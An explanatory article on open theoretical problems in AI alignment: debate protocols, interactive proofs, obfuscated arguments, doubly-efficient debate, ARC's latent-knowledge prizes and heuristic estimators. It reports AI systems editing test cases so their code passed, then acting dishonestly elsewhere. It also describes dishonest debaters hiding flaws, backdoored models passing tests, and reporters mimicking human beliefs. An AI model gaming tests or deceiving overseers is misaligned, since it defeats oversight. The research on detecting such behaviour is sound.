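# Open problems in AI alignment written for theorists

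## What alignment is, and the theory these problem lists rely on

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, including where they cannot check the result themselves. Since 2023, government institutes, nonprofits and workshops have published lists of open alignment problems for people who prove theorems. They include complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and communication a computation needs, and learning theorists, who study how many examples a learner needs. They also include game theorists and economists, who study how agents respond to incentives.

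In much of AI training, developers reward answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This works only if the ratings are right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so a lawyer must read every passage to rate the draft reliably, and all that reading yields a single training example. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to give correct training feedback on work too complex for them to judge unaided.

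Wrong feedback can cause harm beyond the task at hand. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that learned to edit test cases so that their code always passed. Some of those systems then acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Experimenters can measure an oversight method's errors only on questions whose answers they know. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody can check. The remaining doubt is about whether the assumptions hold, which people can at least debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar reason in its problem list for complexity theorists, *Computational Complexity Theory*. AISI argues there that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as experiments, and that theory can establish when a supervision method is impossible and how large its error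 can get.

Mathematics already has a case where a simple checker is enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs as code that a program can check. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified the statement and the proof within about a day, using several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full. Still, nobody had to trust Claude to accept that the result is true. A contract has no such checker, because whether a clause is acceptable depends on human judgement.

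### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. Theorists use "polynomial time" as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.

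NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" can be made true by choosing true or false for each variable. Setting a and c to true makes this formula true, and one pass through the formula confirms it. Finding such a choice for a formula with thousands of variables can be far harder than checking one.

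How much harder is a matter of conjecture. For some 25 years theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, treats the hypothesis as refuted, though Fortnow had not checked the proof. He adds that the new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential and gives nothing new for many other NP problems. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible and can serve many of the same purposes. Whether P and NP differ at all is a separate question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that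 the proofs of an algebraic analogue, which OpenAI and Anthropic released on 23 November, do not settle it. This matters for alignment because a proof that no feasible adversary can cheat usually rests on some such conjecture.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. To count the primes with up to n binary digits, a program can check all 2ⁿ candidates while storing only the current number and a running total. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE too, since a program can try all the witnesses one at a time, reusing the same memory.

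Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, matched these classes to what a human supervisor can do. If she can perform the task herself, an AI system can learn by imitating her, which corresponds to P. If she can only recognise a good result, as with a robot's backflip, this corresponds to NP. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges the outcome. They argued that this oversight method could in principle reach PSPACE, but they offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical training to get that far.

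### Interactive proofs and oracles

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong prover whom it does not trust. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. Otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

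A protocol needs completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds with high probability. Soundness means that no prover with a false claim succeeds, except with small probability. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE problem this way if the prover has unlimited computing power. Work on AI usually also requires the honest prover to run in polynomial time, since an AI system is powerful but not unlimited.

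Shamir's theorem applies to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, which a good contract does not have. To bring tasks without one into the theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can inspect (black-box access). The oracle stands for human judgement, and also for things like search results or sensor readings. For the contract, it takes a clause and returns 1 if the expert would accept it and 0 if not. A contract of 400 clauses is sound if the oracle returns 1 for every clause.

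IP = PSPACE is false in general when the computation includes an oracle. Shamir's proof translates the computation into algebra, which requires access to the computation's inner workings. Li and colleagues point out that, for human judgement, this would mean reading the code that implements it. A result that holds for every oracle is said to "relativize". AISI researchers think an interactive proof must relativize to matter for AI safety. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give as the reason that nobody knows what capabilities future systems will have.

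The oracle is a generous idealisation, since its answers define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead assumes a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes, so its guarantees depend on two error rates that have to be supplied for each application. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves list handling an oracle that errs on some queries as an open problem.

### Learning, games and the strength of a guarantee

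Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning formally defines learning from examples. A learner sees randomly drawn cases with their correct labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. A class of rules is efficiently PAC learnable if some polynomial-time learner does this for every ε and δ.

Suppose an accountant flags every invoice above a limit she never discloses. A learner collects invoices and takes the smallest flagged amount as the limit. About ln(1/δ)/ε invoices are enough for confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is below ε, so 300 invoices give 95 percent confidence of an error rate below 1 percent. The guarantee no longer holds if next year's invoices come from a different source. This is an ongoing concern for AI systems too, because the situations they meet in use differ from those in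 training.

Several of the problems that follow describe training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine that an employee hides a false receipt in one of ten folders and an auditor wins by finding it. If she has time to open all ten, that plan wins against anything he does. A plan that does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does, is a dominant strategy. If she can open only one folder, her best choice depends on his habits: the thickest folder against a man who always uses the thickest, the last against a man who always uses the last. A Stackelberg equilibrium fits this second situation. One player commits to a strategy, and the other knows it and picks the best reply. (An employee who rolls a ten-sided die has no habit to exploit, and she then wins one time in ten.)

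For oversight, a dominant honest strategy wins against every form of cheating, while a Stackelberg guarantee means only that each form has its own winning reply, which somebody still has to find. Li and colleagues call the Stackelberg guarantee technically much weaker, and they expect training to be more stable where honesty is dominant.

Guarantees also differ in which inputs they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, and an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs from some distribution. The invoice rule is average-case because it may fail on 1 percent of invoices. That is tolerable unless a supplier learns which invoices the rule fails on and sends only those. AISI's list includes a similar problem in AI, a model with a backdoor. Such a model behaves differently on one particular trigger input, so it can pass any test that samples ordinary inputs.

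### Can a person supervise a smarter system?

That question is too imprecise for any theorem to answer, but Li and colleagues show how to make it precise with an example. An AI agent has written a research paper that depends on a statistical assumption. The supervisors will accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

| Part of the model | In the example |
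|---|---|
| Verifier | A person with little time, who can count labels and draw lots |
| Prover | The AI agent, which has read all 99 papers and labels each one "supports" or "does not" |
| Oracle | An expert who reads one paper and gives the correct label |
| Class of problems | Majority votes over the expert's answers |
| Query budget | 17 papers for the expert to read |

The formal question is then whether some procedure lets the verifier accept true claims from an honest prover and reject false ones with probability at least 99 percent, whatever a dishonest prover does, while the expert reads at most 17 papers.

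Suppose the agent labels 66 of 99 papers as supporting the assumption. If the claim that a majority support it is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. The verifier draws one of the 66 at random and sends it to the expert, who finds a wrong label with probability at least 17/66, or about a quarter. After 17 independent draws, a false claim goes undetected less than 1 percent of the time. An honest agent always passes. With 99,000 papers and the same two-thirds share, 17 draws would still be enough.

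Now suppose the agent labels exactly 50 papers as supporting. One wrong label is enough to make the claim false, and a random draw finds it one time in 50. No cleverer procedure helps, because the agent can send the same messages whether all 50 labels are right or one is wrong, and the verifier can't distinguish these cases unless its expert reads the mislabeled paper. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that, to be right 99 percent of the time in either case, the verifier needs the expert to read at least 49 papers.

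So the answer is "no" for majority votes in general and "yes" for those with a wide margin. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, generalize the "yes" to robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one of their protocols, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε queries, however long the computation is. That protocol guards only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Others in the paper hold against any prover but require more work from the verifier. The paper also reports a general "no" result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that no interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle.

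A "yes" of this kind means that if the task fits the class and the expert is right, the trainer gets a correct signal about which answers to reward. It doesn't settle whether training on that signal produces an honest agent, or whether real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues think many real tasks are robust or can be made so, for instance by having several people answer the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps less when the people share a bias.

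A "no" means that for every procedure within the model, some oracle and some prover defeat it. This does not rule out supervision in practice, and theorists mostly respond by changing a row of the table. Chen and colleagues narrowed the class of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues added a second prover. A rival AI that had found which of the 50 labels was wrong could point to it, and the expert would read only one paper. This requires a rival that is honest and able to find the error. Guan and colleagues let the verifier reset the prover to an earlier state and question it again, as one can with an AI model on one's own computers. In their experiment, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries to check computations that made up to 67 million. However, the oracle was a small image classifier, the computations were robust by design, and the method fails if the prover can keep notes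 that the reset does not erase.

The remaining option is to relax the assumption that the oracle is a black box. Li and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that debate protocols of the kind they study cannot get further without doing so. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one of Chen and colleagues' protocols needs only one query, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this form.

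### Who publishes the lists, and for whom

AISI's list is the main example from a government institute. For each problem, it gives a summary, why the problem matters, smaller subproblems and suggested reading. Some subproblems are narrow enough for a single paper, such as whether one factor in a known bound can shrink, and others require a new definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has published its own conjectures, and AISI's page repeats one of them. Workshop participants have also produced lists of open questions. Prize competitions offer money for solving a stated problem, so they have to specify in advance what would count as a solution.

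The intended reader is a specialist in some branch of theory who is usually new to AI safety. AISI's page uses terms such as "circuit complexity" and "multi-prover interactive proofs" without defining them, but explains the safety motivation for nearly every problem.

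## 2018 to 2023: debate between AI systems becomes a problem in complexity theory

Four years before the first paper on debate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published its own list of open problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for problems that were tractable (concrete enough for immediate progress), uncrowded (ordinary AI research might not solve them), focused (useful for building aligned systems in particular), and unsafe to hand over to future AI systems. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because many people already worked on it. The agenda states its problems in paragraphs headed "Technical problem". One starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of induction, in which a learner predicts a stream of bits from an environment outside itself.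 The task is to define the learner's problem formally when the learner is part of that environment. This suits readers who know logic, probability and the theory of computation and are willing to invent definitions before they prove anything, whereas debate came to theorists with its definitions and a first theorem in place.

### The debate game and its theorem

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting.

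Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They don't discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each statement has to answer the one before. A debate can therefore be short, since it follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. An amateur who cannot judge the opening move can still count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about the opening.

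The theorem models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. Without debaters, H can answer only questions in P. If Alice may supply a statement x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H accept, which gives NP. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer is "yes" when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further statement adds another alternating quantifier. By a textbook result, such formulas with polynomially many moves express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Therefore, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

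Their example is counting primes. Say Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying. She then splits that half, and so on.

| Round | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
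| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up to the claim it came from and tests a single number, 15, which is 3 times 5. Alice can't avoid being caught by telling a different lie, because a false total has at least one false half. Each extra round doubles the range of numbers the debate can cover, so the judge needs only 200 rounds for numbers of up to 200 binary digits.

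Bob has a much harder job, because to object in the first round he must know how many primes each half contains. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps for numbers of that size, which is far from feasible. Their theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It also assumes a judge who never errs. They named both simplifications in the first item of their future work, "richer theoretical models".

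Irving and colleagues also had no natural protocol for disputes about simulations that involve chance. The halving trick settles disputes about a long deterministic simulation, since Alice can give the state at the halfway point and Bob can say which half is wrong. But if the simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible and the outcome is absurd.

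The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9 percent of images. Without that rule, the figure was 74.4 percent. Both debaters planned their moves with full access to the judge, and neither could misreport a pixel, so the result is weak evidence about arguments in words.

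### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

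Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered away from the weak part of their case. So the team imposed a structure close to the prime-counting game. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. The next round is about one of those objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates this kind of narrowing to "factored cognition", a proposal in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks small enough to solve.

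Debaters could also exploit ambiguous phrases. A debater could say that "the iceberg's displacement" increases when the air escapes, and later take the phrase to mean either the ice alone or the ice with its air, depending on the objection. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what was said afterward. This is easy to do with an AI model, which can be run again without the later messages. For people, the team proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part should answer. In the complexity model, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

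The rules still treated Alice's argument as sound if Bob could not exhibit a flaw in it. Alice could win with a very large argument that contained a small error, as long as Bob did not know where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question the team was using.

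To defend a wrong answer, the liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong, and supports the answer if the judge accepts it. The liar then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on for many rounds. By the end, the liar is either defending something true or has so many false premises to draw on that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

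Honest arguments looked much like the flawed ones. The team wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. At the end points, the two sides' confidence never differed by more than about 100 versus 96 percent, so a judge often had to be 99 percent sure of a small physics claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from arguments the team constructed itself, and it had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws.

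### One false claim among a million

Barnes and Christiano also give an idealised version in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can decide, and asserts that A is true and that A implies F, which together would establish F. Since F is false, A implies F exactly when A is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false. Bob knows this but cannot tell which one it is.

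Alice can repeat this as often as she likes. To defend any claim X, she picks a new undecided statement C and asserts two things:

- C implies X.
- If C implies X, then X is true.

A debater can split a claim X into two claims, "if C, then X" and "if not C, then X", where C is any statement. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, only the first is false when C is true, and only the second is false when C is false. If she starts with a false claim and splits every claim in each of 20 rounds, she ends up with about a million claims, exactly one of which is false.

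Bob must choose a half in every round. If he can only guess, he reaches the false claim about one time in a million. Otherwise the judge sees a true claim and awards the debate to Alice. Changing the judge's rule doesn't help. Suppose the judge distrusts any large argument whose critic says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." A dishonest critic can say that about every honest argument of the same size. Inspecting a step would rarely show the judge which arguments are flawed, because almost every step in this kind of flawed argument is right.

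The undecided statements need not be artificial. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and nobody has published its factors. An honest debater can show that it is not prime by running a primality test and proving the test correct. The liar says that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could always say which, about a thousand such answers would let him find a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular lie would fool a judge, since Bob might convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring, so any flaw in the proof would have been found. Bob had no similar reply to the physics arguments.

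Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally infeasible. The human debates added evidence that a dishonest debater can deliberately create such situations in ordinary language.

The 2018 theorem is still true as stated. Its proof requires Bob to pick the false half every time, which he can do with unlimited computing power, by factoring the number or deciding A. With a polynomial-time Bob, the proof fails at this step. Barnes and Christiano had known that real debaters would be bounded, but they had hoped that an AI system's own compact concepts would guide it through arguments too large for anyone to write down. They now concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the checker may toss coins and has to be right with good probability. A witness in MA has polynomial length, so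 debate would cover only arguments that the debaters could write out in full.

Debate can still work if the argument is small enough for the honest side to find a single flaw, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong, in which case a random check will find an error. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no argument of either sort. For those, people would need a reason to trust what a model has learned from data without a step-by-step argument for it, and ARC's later work on latent knowledge is about that problem. Obfuscated arguments remain central to the theory. As of July 2026, Chen and colleagues give them as their example of the limitations that recent work on debate has focused on.

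### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater must run in polynomial time while the dishonest one may use any amount of computation. The verifier must do far less work than either debater and may ask a person only a few questions. The name refers to the efficiency of the honest debater and the verifier.

As in the contract example, an oracle represents human judgement, which has no exact definition. The oracle also lets the model count human effort separately. A debater's query represents an AI system predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time, while a verifier's query requires a person to answer. The human effort for one training example is therefore measured by the number of queries the verifier makes. After training, the debate still runs, but without people, and users accept Alice's answer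 unless Bob objects.

In the simplest case, where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the entire computation, including her prediction of the human answer at every point that needs one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right and Bob wins if it is wrong.

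Bob does the whole computation himself, so he can name a wrong step if Alice is lying, and there is none to name if she is honest. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T, where the log factor comes from tracking positions in the transcript. The verifier's time grows with the length of one question and with log T, while the number of human answers stays constant. For a contract of 40,000 clauses, each debater forms about 40,000 opinions and the lawyer reads one clause. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" is a theorem for tasks of this type.

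This protocol lets the verifier read selected parts of the transcript, which the paper counts as a form of cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version without cross-examination, based on the halving trick, in which the verifier's time grows with the memory the computation uses. Halving causes no problem there because Bob has enough computing power to recompute both halves.

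People disagree with each other and with themselves, so the paper's main protocol uses an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Suppose the debate is over a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to drop studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a rater would see such a flaw, say three quarters. The computation needs a definite answer to continue, so the debaters simulate a coin toss with that bias. Each independently names a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. The answer is "flawed" if the result is at most 0.75. If either debater chooses at random, the result is random too, so Alice cannot pick convenient outcomes. This method handles simulations with chance events, which Irving and colleagues had left open. Bob may stop the debate whenever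 he thinks a stated probability is wrong. The verifier then asks many raters that one question, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure.

The protocol has to limit how much small errors in the probabilities add up. The paper calls a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most some amount changes the final probability by less than K times that amount. Suppose a contract passes only if raters approve all 400 clauses. If the chance of approval for each clause drops from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that the contract passes falls from 100 to 67 percent, so K is above 300. K is only about 5 for a majority vote in which 70 percent of a large number of answers are "yes", because small shifts don't change the majority. The number of human answers in the theorem grows with K², since telling two probabilities apart takes more samples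 the closer they are. The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, and K for the 400-clause contract is far above that limit.

In the noisy case, "a constant amount of human judgement" can still be a large amount. With the numbers printed in the protocol, a computation with K = 1 needs about 20 million human answers when Bob stops the debate. The protocol was meant to show how the amount of work grows, and a Lean proof also checks the theorem with somewhat different constants. The honest side is only guaranteed to win three times in five, so one would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

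In the last two theorems, Alice proposes the solution herself. If the researcher asks whether caffeine helps, Alice supplies a plan for answering the question and justifies every part of it. Bob may attack the justification as well as the execution. The theorems cover problems in NP and MA with an oracle. They bound the work of defending a solution but assume that Alice already has one. In the noisy case the class is MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano had given for polynomial-time debaters.

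### The question it left open

Obfuscated arguments cannot arise in these protocols because Alice never makes a claim that Bob cannot check. But she has to write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. The 2018 theorem covers arguments of exponential length, and the 2023 theorems cover arguments of polynomial length, which a patient person could read in full.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by the same research group, explains why even an argument of polynomial length can be too long. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from an enormous body of text, and justifying a shortcut in terms a person can follow might take an argument as long as that text. If the number of steps in the human-readable version is the cube of the original number, a million steps become 10¹⁸, more than either debater can produce.

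The obvious remedy is to bring recursion back, but this may not save work if neither debater can decide some of the entries. Alice writes a short transcript that uses her shortcuts, Bob picks one entry, and Alice expands only that entry into steps that a person can judge. Bob picks one of these steps, and a person checks it. If there are 1,000 entries and each would expand into 1,000 steps, Alice writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million. However, Alice can divide the possible factors of a number like RSA-2048 into 1,000 intervals and claim that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he has to search all the intervals to find it.

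Brown-Cohen and colleagues posed two open questions at the end of the 2023 paper. The general one is whether there is a model in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy, even when the computation has no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. The other is whether their theorems, which assume that debaters predict human answers with great accuracy, would still hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle.

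The follow-up post offers a partial idea for the first question. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice similar interval questions. If she claims to know the answers, he can expose her, since he knows the factors. If she admits that she doesn't, that casts doubt on her claim to know the answers in the original debate. For this to work, Alice must be unable to tell planted questions from real ones. One commenter objected that she might really know the factors of the first number but not the second, and a reply conceded that nobody had a useful way to formalise the assumption that the two numbers are equally hard to factor. The trick also fails for some problems. In proof-of-work puzzles, one has to find a string that, combined with a given string, makes a cryptographic hash function produce a rare kind of output. Anyone can check a solution, but Bob has no feasible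 way to make such a puzzle whose answer he already knows.

In the post, the group asked other theorists for a natural problem that breaks into hard subproblems for which no one can plant answers, and for a clean definition of when planting works. Its next protocol, prover-estimator debate, came out in 2025 and did not use planted questions.

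## 2021 to 2026: the Alignment Research Center's prizes and conjectures

ARC took up the question, left open by the human debates, of how to trust what a model has learned when there is no step-by-step argument for it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its supervisors cannot see.

The Alignment Research Center's example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One model, the predictor, takes a camera feed and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the picture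 would be there.

The obvious remedy is a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for simple break-ins and hope that the reporter generalises to complicated ones. However, two different reporters would get every training question right. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video misleads people, and nobody has correct labels for those cases. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

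Christiano, Cotra and Xu study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a consistent, though not necessarily likely, world in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. In their main test case, both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables depend on each other. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. Translating honestly between these two nets is easy, but the breaker may choose nets for which it is arbitrarily complicated.

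### The 2022 prize

ARC turned the game into a contest with *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), which listed nine features of a hard world. For example, translating honestly can take far more computation than simulating a human, and after successful tampering no further action may reveal that anything is wrong. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features or show that some of them were impossible. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that could be broken only by a new counterexample, and $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC awarded the prizes at its discretion and warned that the rules were not fully precise.

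ARC received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry earned the $50,000 prize. The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post from the time, described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers whom ARC might hire.

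About half of the winners proposed versions of rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI model with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry more useful information than a human simulator's answers. ARC replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants then restricted the answers to a few options and checked them for consistency. A reporter could still encode arbitrary information in its answers to questions that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so the entries won prizes.

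Sam Marks considered a thief who raises a screen showing a film of the diamond. If the screen takes a second to go up, people see it rising on camera. The thief halves that time on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Marks therefore proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning, so honest answers would jump too.

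Other entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by checking how easily one could convert it into a general predictor of human behaviour. This fails if the simulator is obfuscated, meaning its code is scrambled so that nobody can feasibly do anything with it except run it.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The problem also stayed informal. A strategy passed if ARC could not break it with the counterexamples it already had, so two outsiders could not settle between themselves whether a strategy passed. ARC had told entrants that they would probably need to "open up the black box" and make training depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. That requires a precise way to state why a network behaves as it does, which ARC turned to next.

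### Estimates that an argument can revise

We usually can't prove that a network behaves well on every input. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a weaker kind of deductive argument, one that supports an estimate but can be overturned by further argument. They start from the default rule that if nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, E[XY] is estimated as E[X]·E[Y]. This rule was already in use, and Terence Tao had described it in nearly the same form in 2012.

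Twin primes are a good small example. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1,000,000 × 0.0785², or 6,162, values of n. But if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Neither of two independent numbers would be divisible by 3 with probability 4/9, but neither n nor n + 2 is divisible by 3 only when n leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by three quarters.

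| What the argument takes into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Only how common primes are | 6,162 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,324 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,425 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

No row is a proof. The argument about 2 raises the estimate and the argument about 3 then lowers it, so someone who wanted a high figure could give the first argument and omit the second.

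A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and an argument π and returns an estimate, G(Y | π). The main open problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is whether some estimator accepts the intuitively valid uses of the default rule without also accepting spurious arguments. In an alignment application, Y might be the probability that a network produces a harmful output, and π a description of the mechanisms inside it. ARC also hopes to use such arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a network's output looks normal but arises from a different mechanism than usual. If the predictor normally shows a diamond because there is one, showing a diamond because something covers the lens would be an anomaly. When ARC announced the paper, it called the problem central to its approach to latent knowledge.

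Much of the later work proposes conditions that any good estimator should meet. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies two of them for logical circuits. One is linearity, meaning the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates. The other is respect for proofs, meaning the estimate must agree with any fact proved in π. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for a family of quantities would predictably be too low on average, it should already have raised them.

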